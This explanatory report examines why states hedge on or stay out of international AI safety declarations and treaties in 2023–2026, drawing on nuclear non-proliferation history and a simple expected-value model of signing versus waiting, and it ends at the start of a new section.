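# Why states hedge on international AI safety commitments, and how agreements cope with those that stay out

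## Which AI safety commitments exist, and who has stayed outside

On 9 November 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted a meeting on the safety of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. About 50 people took part, some in Paris and some by video. They included heads of government, researchers, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, two American companies that build such models. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a declaration. According to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), six states signed it: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The United States and China did not sign.

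At several international meetings on AI since 2023, governments have sent ministers, lent experts and agreed that advanced AI carries risks, but many did not sign when the host circulated a text that asked for something definite. Researchers and diplomats disagree about why. They also disagree about whether the states inside an agreement should make joining easy for those outside, penalise them for staying out, or offer them special terms. Both disputes rest on the record of who joined what, which is less clear than it appears, partly because states keep signing after the meetings end.

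### The terms

A *holdout* is a state that stays outside an agreement even though the agreement's makers want it to join. Sierra Leone was missing from the first list of Paris Call signatories, but it was a holdout only if somebody had asked it to sign. The United States fits the definition better, since a member of its cabinet took part in the meeting.

A *middle power* is a state other than the United States or China that has significant diplomatic, economic or technical influence. Middle powers include the United Kingdom, India, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, which has a small population but a lot of money for data centres.

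*Hedging* means keeping several options open by avoiding firm commitments, while cooperating with more than one side. A state that makes no promises is not hedging if it works with nobody, because it is absent, or if it works closely with only one camp, because it has more or less picked that camp.

Many states outside an agreement still attend its meetings, observe its talks, share data with its members or follow its rules. Bessent's presence on 9 November is a small example of this *informal participation*.

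An agreement's *breadth* is how many states belong to it, and which ones. Its *depth* is how far it requires a state to act differently from how it would have acted anyway, so depth varies from one member to the next. A promise to publish the results of government tests on AI models requires little change from a country whose testing institute already publishes them, and more from a country that would first have to set up an institute.

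### Endorsing, signing, ratifying and observing

The Paris Call is a political declaration, although newspapers report that states "signed" it. A government that *endorses* such a text supports it publicly but takes on no legal duty, though it may lose face if it later ignores the text. Officials sometimes make this explicit. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which two ministers signed in two copies in Oslo on 12 November 2026, states that it "does not create rights or obligations under international or domestic law". A signature is therefore weak evidence that a text is binding, because that depends on whether the states meant to bind themselves.

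States do intend to be bound by a treaty, and they join it in stages. *Signing* comes early. Under the general law of treaties, a state that has signed must avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose until it either joins fully or makes clear that it will not. *Ratifying* is the act by which a state agrees to be bound, and in many countries the government needs a vote in parliament first. Even after a state ratifies, the treaty may not take effect until other states have ratified it too.

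The clearest binding case in AI is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened it for signature in September 2024. According to the Council of Europe, five signatories must ratify the convention before it can take effect, including at least three of the organisation's member states. Lawyers call this kind of rule a minimum participation clause. Once the requirement is met, the convention takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period ends.

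*Observing* has two senses. A state or an organisation can observe a negotiation by attending without being a full party to the talks, as companies, campaign groups and academics did while governments drafted the Council of Europe convention. A state can also observe a rule, which means following it, even if the rule belongs to an agreement the state never joined.

### The main texts

The table lists by date the texts that come up most often in arguments about holdouts. All are non-binding declarations or statements except the Council of Europe convention and the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organisation.

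| Text | Date | What the participants ask or promise | Who joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), The Hague | February 2023 | General principles for military uses of AI | About 60 states |
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | A global approach to AI risks, and more study of them | 28 countries |
| Seoul Statement of Intent | May 2024 | Cooperation on the science of AI safety | 10 states and the European Union |
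| Blueprint for Action, second REAIM summit, Seoul | September 2024 | Further principles for military AI | About 60 states |
| Council of Europe convention (binding once in force) | Open since September 2024 | Use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law | 13 signatories by February 2025 |
| Paris AI Action Summit statement | February 2025 | "Open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI | 58 countries |
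| Pathways to Action, third REAIM summit, A Coruña | February 2026 | Testing, legal review, training and record-keeping for military AI, all voluntary | 35 of 85 attending states at the close; 45 later |
| New Delhi Declaration | February 2026 | No concrete commitments | About 90 endorsers |
| World AI Cooperation Organisation | July 2026 | A new intergovernmental body, with China's backing | 29 founding signatories |
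| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | September 2026 | Mandatory testing before release, shared standards, a possible international institution | Leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission at launch; about 30 countries by early November |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | November 2026 | Common evaluation methods, oversight by national authorities, incident reporting | 6 states on 9 November; 9 on 10 November |

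The New Delhi Declaration, from the AI summit that India hosted in February 2026, is the broadest text here but has almost no depth. Its endorsers accepted no concrete commitments, so a government could endorse it without changing anything at home. India also co-organised the Paris summit of February 2025, which produced an earlier broad declaration. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported that 58 countries signed it, including China and India.

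The Call for Control is more pointed. Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, and Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, launched it on 21 September 2026. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) contains the full text, which is short and comes down to three requests. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before they release a model and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. Governments should coordinate standards, report serious incidents to one another and see that countries in every region have access to expertise. Members of the United Nations should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, make verification possible and call states together when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds. (Verification means checking that companies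 or states do what they promised.)

Most of the Call for Control is addressed to parties other than its signatories. Its request to companies uses the word "mandatory", but no signatory promises to pass the law that would make testing mandatory. A leader who signs has taken a public position and could be embarrassed by it later, but strictly speaking, a signatory government has promised very little about its own conduct.

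Signatories of the Paris Call go somewhat further, because much of their text begins "we commit". The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the wording, in which governments, researchers and developers commit to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, and to keep a public repository that could hold test methods and results. They also commit to comply strictly with safety standards under the oversight of national authorities. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. Signatory developers have the most specific duty, which is to build mechanisms that can shut a model down, including during training and internal use.

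The declaration still has weaknesses. Its safety standards are those that each country's own authorities "established or recognized", so a state with lax standards could comply without effort. On an international mechanism for reporting incidents, the signatories agree only that it is worth exploring whether one would help. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks teeth, and Stanciuc noted that it sets no shared limits on risk. The official versions also differ. In the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories urge quick results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch version and the French presidency's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) also list verification, which is among the harder things to ask of a government or a company.

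The REAIM series deals with armed forces. In the 2026 text, REAIM participants invite "all stakeholders, as applicable" to take a series of steps. States should review the legality of AI-enabled weapons, keep audit trails, train the people who operate the systems, and ensure that AI decision-support tools do not replace human judgement. They might appoint a national contact such as a Chief Responsible AI Officer. They could also exchange policy information with each other, arrange visits, and consider crisis-communication lines to prevent accidental escalation. The drafters stress that these confidence-building measures are voluntary, and they qualify some further with phrases like "where consistent with national security".

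Of the 85 states at the summit, 50 left without endorsing the commitments, even though these were voluntary and carefully worded.

The record suggests a trade-off between depth and breadth, but the evidence is limited. The New Delhi Declaration, which contains no commitments, has about 90 endorsers, while the Paris Call, which uses "we commit" the most, has nine. These two are hard to compare because their subjects differ and the count of nine is only one day old. The declaration also came out of a large summit and the Paris Call out of a meeting of about 50 people, companies and researchers included, so many fewer governments had the chance to sign on the day. The REAIM summits make a fairer comparison, since the same series asked for endorsements three times. Support fell from about 60 states to 45 as the texts moved from principles towards practice. That fits a trade-off, though three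 data points cannot rule out other causes, and the world changed a good deal between 2023 and 2026.

### How the lists grew

Counting holdouts on the day a summit closes overstates their number, because some states endorse later. REAIM's 2026 text had 35 endorsers when the summit closed, but the list in the *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, now has 45. If all ten later endorsers attended the summit, 40 of the 85 states there have still not endorsed the text, down from 50 at the close.

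The Call for Control grew at a similar pace. It launched with 22 leaders from 20 countries, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). Two of the leaders were from Finland, and one, Ursula von der Leyen, signed for the European Commission. A day later, Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) put the number of countries at 21. By 25 September it had reached 26, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026). On 2 November, Teraz.sk's *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (2026) reported about 30 countries, including Norway, Canada and South Africa, backing what appears to be the same text.

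On 9 November, Canada's government listed six states that had endorsed the Paris Call and noted that the statement was still open to new endorsements. The Dutch government's list of 10 November has nine, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The company Sakana AI and four civil society groups are on Canada's list but not on the Dutch one. Some of them may have withdrawn, or a Dutch official may have copied an older or shorter list.

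### Eight middle powers

The next table shows which of eight middle powers have joined the four texts that deal most with conduct. It leaves out the New Delhi Declaration, which contains no commitments, because supporting it reveals little about whether a state would accept any. Each column shows positions on a particular date, so a state marked "no" may have joined since, especially in the case of the Call for Control, which gained about ten countries after its launch.

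| State | Council of Europe convention (February 2025) | REAIM 2026 (list of 45) | Call for Control (launch, 21 September 2026) | Paris Call (10 November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | No | No | No | No |
| United Kingdom | Signed | Yes | No | Yes |
| Japan | Signed | Yes | No | Yes |
| South Korea | No | Yes | No | No |
| United Arab Emirates | No | No | Yes | No |
| Israel | Signed | No | No | No |
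| Brazil | No | No | No | No |
| Netherlands | Only through the European Union | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The eight states show six different patterns, some of them odd. The United Arab Emirates, for example, endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 (The National, 2023), and its foreign minister signed the Call for Control at the launch, but it is missing from the REAIM list and from both early lists of the Paris Call. Yet in the same week as the Paris Call, it was among dozens of countries that backed a separate declaration on AI and children, which Macron presented at the Paris Peace Forum (The National, *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children*, 2026). Its neighbour Bahrain signed both the Call for Control and the Paris Call, so treating the Gulf states as a bloc does little to explain their choices.

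Israel helped negotiate the Council of Europe convention and then signed it, but it is not listed among the states supporting a voluntary text on military AI. This is the reverse of the usual expectation that states accept loose declarations and avoid law. It is less surprising given that the convention does not cover national defence, and that signing without ratifying does not yet bind a state to its provisions. The website of the Council's secretary general, alainberset.ch, lists Israel, the United Kingdom and Norway among the signatories from before February 2025. Canada and Japan signed that month.

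The United Kingdom has been the least predictable of the eight. It convened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In February 2025 it declined to sign the Paris summit statement, which 58 countries accepted (reported in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). It supported REAIM's text in 2026. On 22 September 2026 Stanciuc listed it among the big AI powers missing from the Call for Control, along with the United States, China, France, Japan and India. Stanciuc also mentioned that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the country's coming G20 presidency. Seven weeks later the United Kingdom had joined the Paris Call. Japan's row is identical. France was also missing from the Call for Control in September, then hosted the Paris Call in November.

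South Korea joined the narrower, more technical efforts early on. Only ten states and the European Union back the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), including South Korea, the United Kingdom and Japan. South Korea also hosted the second REAIM summit and endorsed the text of the third. It does not appear on the early lists of supporters for either of the two declarations from the autumn of 2026.

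India and Brazil have four "no" entries each, but both have been active in AI diplomacy, in different ways. Brazil was one of 29 countries, including Russia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela, that signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organisation in July 2026 (AsiaOne, *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body*, 2026). China says the body will promote international cooperation and global governance in AI. India has mainly contributed by hosting or co-hosting summits that produced broad, mild declarations.

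The Netherlands comes closest to joining consistently. It hosted the first REAIM summit, and the European Union's signature covers it on the Council of Europe convention. It is also one of only four states, with Canada, Finland and Norway, on all three lists from 2026: the REAIM list, the launch list of the Call for Control and the Paris Call list of 10 November.

### What a missing signature leaves open

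The evidence does not support counting every "no" in the table as a refusal. The simplest reason is that some states may never have been asked to join. Invitations to these declarations can be informal. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) describes how Støre sought supporters by texting other leaders. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, replied within ten minutes that Canada would join. A leader whose number Støre did not have, or whom he did not think to text, would be missing from the launch list without having decided anything.

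This excuse gets weaker with time. After the Call for Control was published, Støre and Stubb encouraged other countries to join, and the text stayed open for their leaders to sign. A government still absent six weeks later knew it could sign. But others may not have pressed it to do so, and a general invitation is weak grounds for calling a state a holdout.

Some states may not sign at a summit because they run out of time. A text that touches on defence, trade and company law may have to pass through several ministries before a leader can sign it, and hosts often circulate the final wording late. The lists of signatories fit this explanation well. Japan and the United Kingdom appeared on the Paris Call's list within a day, which suggests that they were waiting for clearance or that the page had not yet been updated. Ten states joined the REAIM text after the summit had closed.

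A government may also decline to sign a declaration because it objects to part of the text, even though it shares the aim. For instance, it might accept incident reporting but not verification, or support everything except a new international institution. Governments can only accept or reject a declaration as a whole, so an objection to one clause looks the same as a rejection of all of it.

Absence from a single list does not prove that a country is hedging, as the supporters of the Call for Control show. Of the 20 countries at its launch, 15 were missing from the Paris Call on 10 November, including Germany, Spain, Australia and Singapore. Their leaders had asked for mandatory testing of frontier models only seven weeks before, so they are unlikely to have turned against the idea. Seven of the 20 are also missing from the REAIM list, including Estonia and Latvia, neither of which is plausibly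 hedging between Washington and Beijing.

### What would count as evidence of hedging

A state's later behaviour can help show why it did not sign. A state that was short of time should sign within weeks. A state that disliked the wording will probably have proposed changes, and should sign once the drafters accept them or join another text that leaves out the clause it objected to. A hedging state would keep attending but decline firm promises, whoever the host was, and would go on working with more than one camp. Since one summit cannot reveal this pattern, an observer would have to compare the state's response to several texts with different sponsors.

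Invitation records and successive drafts would help more than lists of signatories. They would show who was asked to join and, if the drafts included each delegation's comments, whether a government had objected to particular words or had stayed silent and then declined. Public explanations also have some value, and some delegates at the 2026 REAIM summit gave reasons for not signing, but a diplomat's stated reason may not be the real one.

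The second half of the definition, cooperation with more than one side, needs its own evidence. Brazil's place in the World AI Cooperation Organisation ties it to a project China supports, but calling it a hedger would also require evidence that it works with American or European efforts, for example through shared testing in the network of national AI evaluation institutes. The United Arab Emirates signed the Call for Control alongside Western governments, so the missing evidence is of comparable cooperation with China on AI.

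Even a complete file of this kind could mislead, because a state that depends on a foreign supplier for its AI chips might avoid the same texts out of fear of that supplier, not to hedge. The best evidence would come from a government whose circumstances changed while the text stayed the same. If it signed soon after a supplier or an ally dropped its objections, outside pressure would be the likelier explanation for its earlier refusal. If the pressure ended and the government still would not commit, while it kept working with both camps, the case that it was hedging would be much stronger.

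## The view that states stay out to keep their options open

A government can usually sign a declaration a year late, but once it has signed, it can change its mind only by going back on a public promise. The view that states stay out as a form of insurance starts from this difference. Nobody knows how powerful AI will become or which countries will control it, so a state may give up some benefits of membership for now to stay free to act if things go badly.

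AI declarations are too few and too recent to test this idea well. Researchers on alliances and nuclear weapons have studied it for much longer, and their cases include states that never joined a treaty and states that held out for years before giving in.

### Hedging between great powers

Kuik Cheng-Chwee, a political scientist at the National University of Malaysia, defines hedging as "insurance-seeking alignment behavior" in *Hedging as a Policy Without Pronouncement*. Kuik thinks states hedge when the stakes are high and the future is very uncertain. Both conditions matter, just as a farmer would have little reason to insure a crop if next summer's weather were known or the crop were worth very little.

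On this account, a hedging state signals that it takes no side between the great powers. It spreads its trade and security ties widely enough that no single partner can coerce it. It also adopts policies that offset one another, for example by deferring to a powerful neighbour on one issue and defying it on another. Kuik contrasts this with *balancing*, where a state sides with one power against another and arms itself, and with *bandwagoning*, where it sides with a rising or threatening power for profit or safety. In Kuik's comparison of defence documents, Malaysia and Vietnam hedge while Australia balances. Kuik also counts Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, two of the eight middle powers compared earlier, as hedging states.

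Hardly any government admits to hedging. Officials prefer words like "non-aligned" or "equidistant", partly because hedging sounds indecisive or two-faced. A state that announces it is hedging also tells its partners that it distrusts them, and so creates some of the risk it wanted to avoid. That would explain why no foreign ministry says it is waiting to see how the AI race turns out. This reluctance also makes the theory hard to refute, because governments will deny hedging whether or not they are doing it.

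In *Reassessing Hedging*, Lim and Cooper define hedging as sending signals that leave it unclear how far a smaller state shares a great power's security interests. They exclude activities that require no sacrifice from a state. By their definition, hedging is much rarer than people assume, because many Asian states have a treaty alliance with the United States or a serious territorial conflict with China, and either one pushes them towards balancing. Sending a minister to an AI summit is therefore poor evidence of hedging, since it requires little of the state and allies will not read much into it.

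Scholars have not settled which definition is better. Haacke and Ciorciari (2022) complain that researchers use "hedging" in conflicting ways, some for a position between two powers and others for a mixture of economic engagement and fallback security plans. In *Theorizing Hedging* (2026), Kuik concludes that a state's international position largely explains whether it hedges, while domestic politics explains how. Lists of signatories are therefore harder to interpret, because two states in the same position could hedge in opposite ways, one by signing nothing and the other by signing texts from every camp.

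### Keeping a bomb within reach

Nuclear hedging is a narrower idea, in which a state does not build a bomb but keeps the skills and facilities to build one fairly quickly. Ariel Levite's *Never Say Never Again* places this strategy between pursuing nuclear weapons and giving them up, and uses it to explain why the dozens of nuclear-armed states that people predicted in the 1960s never appeared. Levite gives most of the credit to the United States, which created a political climate that rewarded restraint. But some hedging states might abandon that restraint if circumstances changed.

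*Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation* (Narang 2017) treats hedging as one of four ways states approach the bomb. Narang's later book, *Seeking the Bomb*, divides hedgers into three types by their circumstances, as *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy* (Shaw 2022) summarises. A state that faces no acute threat is a *technical hedger*, which develops technology useful for a bomb without deciding whether to build one. A state that faces an acute threat but has a formal guarantee from a great power is an *insurance hedger*, which would build a bomb if the guarantee failed. A threatened state without a guarantee is a *hard hedger* if its politicians cannot agree on whether to build a bomb. If they agree to build one, the state is no longer hedging.

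Japan is the clearest insurance hedger. One of its defence ministers called the country's civilian nuclear programme a "latent deterrent". When the region becomes more dangerous, Japanese leaders tend to mention the nuclear option in public, and the United States responds by repeating its promise to protect Japan. MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear* gives Argentina and Brazil as examples of technical hedgers, and Sweden and Switzerland as examples of hard hedgers.

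All five of these countries belong to the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). The treaty forbids them to acquire nuclear weapons but lets them enrich uranium and run reactors under safeguards, which are inspections and accounting by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). They could join and still keep most of their options. If states can hedge inside a binding treaty with inspectors, they can surely hedge inside a voluntary declaration, so a state that wants to hedge needs another reason to stay out. The most likely reason is that the text would restrict the capability the state wants to keep.

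### Why Israel and Pakistan refused the NPT

Joining the NPT would have denied Israel and Pakistan the option of having nuclear weapons. The treaty recognises a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Any other country that joins must do so without nuclear weapons and accept safeguards on all its nuclear material in peaceful use.

Israel is a small country that had fought several wars with its neighbours by the time the NPT opened for signature, and it had no mutual defence treaty with the United States. Its leaders saw a nuclear capability as a last resort if a conventional war went badly. They have never confirmed having one, and they have argued that peace in the region must come before disarmament. Joining the NPT would have meant opening the Dimona reactor, which made material for Israel's nuclear programme, to inspectors. *The smiling Buddha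 effect* (O'Mahoney, 2020) describes how the United States planned in 1974 to sell reactors to Israel, then added a demand for safeguards on every nuclear facility in the country. Israel backed away from the deal, perhaps to protect Dimona.

Pakistan stayed out of the NPT because of India. It had lost its eastern half, now Bangladesh, in the 1971 war with India, despite belonging to two American-backed alliances. India tested a nuclear device in May 1974. Pakistani governments said they would join the NPT if India did, and in 1979 they proposed joining together. India, which objected to the treaty as unequal, did not accept. Pakistan then built its own weapons, and the United States tolerated this for much of the 1980s because it needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. Narang calls this kind of programme "sheltered pursuit".

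These cases show that a state can refuse a treaty for serious security reasons even when it does not object to the treaty's purpose. They are weaker evidence that states stay out to keep their options open, because both countries went on to build weapons and for most of the period were protecting a decision they had already made. Pakistan's offer to sign alongside India best fits the insurance view, since it tied Pakistan's restraint to India's.

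### A worked example of signing or waiting

A numerical example illustrates the logic of waiting. Suppose that signing an AI agreement now brings a state benefits worth *s* = 10, such as shared test results and a say in future standards. With probability *p* = 0.3, AI proves decisive in war or in the economy while the state's rivals remain unbound. In that bad case, a signatory loses *v* = 30 because of the restrictions. A state that waits avoids this loss and can still sign later if the bad case does not occur, though signing late reduces its benefit by *d* = 2.

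| Choice | Bad case (probability 0.3) | Otherwise (probability 0.7) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign now | 10 − 30 = −20 | 10 | 10 − 9 = 1 |
| Wait | 0 | 10 − 2 = 8 | 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 |

Signing is worth 1, which is better than never joining, but waiting is worth 5.6, so the state waits. A diplomat who asks only whether the agreement would benefit the state will wrongly expect it to sign.

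In general, waiting is better when *d*(1 − *p*), the expected loss from joining late, is less than *p*(*v* − *s*), the expected net loss that the state avoids by staying out. Here the two values are 1.4 and 6, so waiting is clearly better.

Informal participation makes waiting even more attractive, because a state that can attend the meetings and read the test results without joining misses less in the meantime. If this lowers *d* from 2 to 0.5, waiting is worth 0.7 × 9.5, or 6.65. Hosts who welcome observers in the hope that they will eventually sign may therefore give them a reason to stay out.

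Waiting loses its advantage if the loss from delay is large enough. With *d* at 9, waiting is worth 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, and the state signs. The decision changes when *d* is about 8.6, so members would have to withhold most of the benefit from latecomers to persuade this state to sign. They could also try to lower *p* or *v*. With *d* still at 2, the state would sign if *p* fell below 1 in 11, or if a right to withdraw reduced *v* below about 14.7.

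The example assumes, generously, that the agreement will still be open later on similar terms and that the state will find out which case it is in before it has to decide. It also treats *p* as fixed, although rivals may be watching one another. If each waits for the rest to be bound, the bad case becomes more likely for everyone.

For a middle power, the most doubtful assumption is that staying out avoids the whole loss of 30. A country with no company able to build frontier AI may be badly off in the bad case whether or not it signed. If it would lose 25 of the 30 anyway, signing is still worth 1 but waiting is worth 5.6 − 7.5 = −1.9, so the state should sign. The insurance argument is therefore much stronger for a country that could plausibly build the technology than for one that will have to buy it.

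### When waiting became expensive

In the 1970s several countries had signed the NPT but put off ratifying it. O'Mahoney's study of Italy, Japan and South Korea uses diplomatic records from the time. It comes close to a natural test of the example because two of the quantities changed within about two years.

India's nuclear test of May 1974 came first. It suggested that the treaty might not hold and that more countries would soon have the bomb, which in the example's terms raised *p*. Japan and Italy grew more hesitant to ratify, as the insurance view predicts. Japan's prime minister, Kakuei Tanaka, said in June that ratification was under serious reconsideration. The head of Japan's Nuclear Materials Control Center reported that right-wing members of the ruling party now spoke openly about keeping a nuclear option, which none of them would have done two months before. In Italy, foreign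 ministry officials looked for ways to delay or avoid a parliamentary vote.

Japan also lost little by waiting. The United States was offering reactors and fuel to Egypt and Israel, neither of which had ratified the treaty, and Japanese opponents of ratification pointed out that Japan evidently did not need to join to get supplies. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser and later secretary of state, had even secretly told Japan that the United States did not want it to ratify, because it wanted China to remain unsure about Japanese intentions.

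India's nuclear test led the United States and Canada, both nuclear suppliers, to put more pressure on states that had stayed out. Canada told Italy that it would consider a uranium deal only after Italy ratified. American officials hinted that Italy's access to nuclear fuel, and to export credits for new power stations, also depended on ratification. Kissinger reversed his advice to Japan. Canada agreed to supply reactors to South Korea only if South Korea ratified.

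Italian officials asked for a waiver that would have brought a European safeguards agreement into force for Italy without Italy ratifying the NPT. Italy could then have met its suppliers' inspection requirements while remaining outside the treaty. This was an attempt to lower *d*, and Italy's partners recognized this and refused. Italy ratified in May 1975. Its prime minister, Aldo Moro, explained that the countries supplying its uranium had made deliveries conditional on ratification. South Korea ratified early the same year, and Japan followed in June 1976.

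The sequence fits the example well, but that may be weak evidence for the insurance view, because almost any decision can be explained afterwards by choosing suitable values of *p* and *d*. The same history supports a simpler account, in which suppliers gave orders and customers obeyed. But the insurance view also explains why these governments were hesitating before the pressure began, and why the Indian test made them hesitate more. O'Mahoney does not claim that pressure alone settled the matter, and notes that Japan was also negotiating with the IAEA over safeguards during this period.

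### Which states joined early, and which late

Three countries are a small sample, and researchers have looked for patterns across many more. In a 2004 paper on when and why countries join the NPT, Christopher Way and Karthika Sasikumar considered many economic, security and political motives. According to O'Mahoney, they also looked at combinations of motives, such as a dangerous neighbourhood together with a defence pact, or advanced industry and high energy needs.

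The defence pact matters most here because, if insurance explains delay, a threat should affect a state differently depending on whether it has a protector. A threatened state with a reliable ally already has some insurance and can take the risk of signing, while one without such an ally has to provide its own. Japan and South Korea, which have defence pacts, and Israel, which has none, fit that pattern. Pakistan's alliances disappointed it, however, which shows that a pact insures a state only to the extent that the state trusts it.

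Other research suggests that the typical country lost little by staying out. O'Mahoney cites a 2009 study by Matthew Fuhrmann, which found that, on average, NPT membership either had no effect on whether a state received peaceful nuclear technology or made the state less likely to get a cooperation agreement with a supplier. Nearly every country in the world has joined, although the example implies that many would wait if they lost so little by waiting. The natural explanation is that most of them had no realistic prospect of a bomb, so they gave up very little by promising not to build one.

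*Why States Join Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Treaties* (Herzog, 2025) sorts the explanations into five groups: national security, international pressure, global norms, benefits tied to the treaty, and domestic politics. Herzog concludes that the research so far is not enough to choose between them, and that several causes often operate together.

### What delegates said about military AI in 2026

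The best AI evidence for the insurance view comes from the REAIM summit of February 2026, where most attending states did not endorse the joint declaration. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Dawn, cites several attendees and delegates who said that tensions between the United States and its European allies, and uncertainty about how those relations would develop over the coming months and years, had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements.

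The tension was real. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, mentions European fears that the United States might annex Greenland, along with disputes over Ukraine and the regulation of technology companies. A European government unsure whether it could still count on American protection had good reason to avoid new commitments for a while, either because it might need to rely more on its own forces or because it might want to avoid irritating Washington. The first motive is hedging and the second is closer to obedience, but the delegates' remarks do not distinguish between them.

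The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, gave a different reason. He said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they wanted responsible limits on military AI but did not want to restrict themselves while their adversaries advanced. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by refusing restraint whatever the other side does, so a state would never sign and would have no reason to wait for better information. The worked example is milder, because a state is happy to join once it knows that its rivals will not exploit its restraint.

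The strict version of this view does not fit Brekelmans's own government, since the Netherlands endorsed the text. The minister argued that Russia and China were moving so fast that it was urgent both to develop military AI and to work on using it responsibly.

The attendees who explained why "some countries" hesitated may have been guessing about other delegations. Just Security's *Artificial Urgency* (2026) found no official statements from states explaining why they had or had not endorsed the text. It put more weight on the document itself, which was more prescriptive than the one from 2024. Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research who advised on the process, told Reuters that some states were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies even without a legal obligation.

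A more demanding text and hedging can both explain why a state stays out, because firmer commitments raise *v*. The ten late endorsements do not show whether those states were hedging, since a government would sign late whether it was waiting for the situation to become clearer or for its lawyers.

Just Security also questioned the fear of falling behind. It argued that governments and companies loudly advertise their use of military AI, and that the benefits are often less certain than the advertising suggests. But a state can act on an inaccurate estimate of the danger. If its defence ministry believes that *p* is 0.3, the state will wait, even if the true figure is much lower.

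### Whether verification would bring hedgers in

If states wait because they cannot be sure that their rivals are bound, better verification should shorten the wait. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines one method, in which each AI chip would carry a small, protected processor that could prove to outsiders what the chip had been used for, or block forbidden uses. A state considering a treaty would then no longer have to rely on its rivals' assurances.

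Much of their report deals with states that distrust one another. Two rival blocs could each build one of a pair of processors, and every chip would shut down if the two processors disagreed. Countries in neither bloc could then trust the system as long as they believed the blocs were not colluding, and this assurance would matter a great deal to middle powers. Inspectors would also test a random sample of finished devices. If they tested one device in a thousand, a cheat who slipped in 1,000 compromised devices would have a 63% chance of being caught at that stage.

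Aarne and Petrie also model whether a comprehensive agreement of this kind would last and how states might enter it. They find that it could be stable under reasonable assumptions about what states would gain and lose. They acknowledge that the model uses very simple payoffs and treats actions and outcomes as binary. The binary actions seriously limit what the model can show about holdouts, because informal participation falls between joining and refusing.

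In the worked example, verification would have to bring *p* down from 0.3 to below 1/11 (about 0.09) before the state signed at once. Checking chips would not achieve so large a reduction alone if the most important rival had refused to join, because good verification shows whether members comply, and a hedging state often fears a country that is not a member.

### Threatened states that signed anyway

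South Korea, which has never signed a peace treaty with nuclear-armed North Korea, endorsed the 2026 REAIM text. So did Finland, which has a long border with Russia, and Japan, which is within range of North Korean and Chinese missiles. These endorsements do not fit a simple version of the insurance view, which predicts that the states in most danger will be the most reluctant to accept limits on military technology.

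Hedging theorists have a partial answer. Kuik argues that states hedge in response to uncertainty, and that a state facing a direct and obvious threat tends to choose a side. *When Hedging Fails*, whose cases include Ukraine and Georgia, likewise argues that hedging can break down when uncertainty or the available sources of protection change. South Korea, Finland and Japan have American defence commitments, so they have less need to insure themselves by refusing declarations.

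But choosing a side does not explain their signatures, because the United States did not endorse the text. According to RSIS, it was the first REAIM document that neither superpower supported. South Korea had its own reason to sign, because it had founded the series with the Netherlands. More importantly, the text was voluntary and made exceptions for national security, so the loss *v* was close to zero, since a threatened state could endorse the text and still develop any weapon it thought it needed.

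Ukraine's history shows why a threatened state might judge a binding treaty differently. Ukraine inherited Soviet nuclear weapons but did not fully control them. It joined the NPT in 1994 and gave the weapons up in return for assurances that Russia, the United States and the United Kingdom would respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea twenty years later and launched a full invasion in 2022. Whether the weapons would have prevented this is disputed, but any government deciding whether to give up a powerful technology permanently now has that example to consider.

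Israel remains the difficult case. It is threatened and has close American support, but it did not endorse the REAIM text that South Korea accepted. The two countries may have decided differently because complying with the text would have required different things of each. Just Security reports that the Israeli military has used AI systems to identify and track targets in Gaza, and the REAIM text calls on states to ensure that such tools do not replace human judgement. A government already using them in a war could expect critics to quote its endorsement against it immediately. If that was the reason, Israel stayed out to avoid immediate criticism, and it would have had little to gain from waiting to see how the technology developed.

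## The view that states stay out because the bargain is unequal

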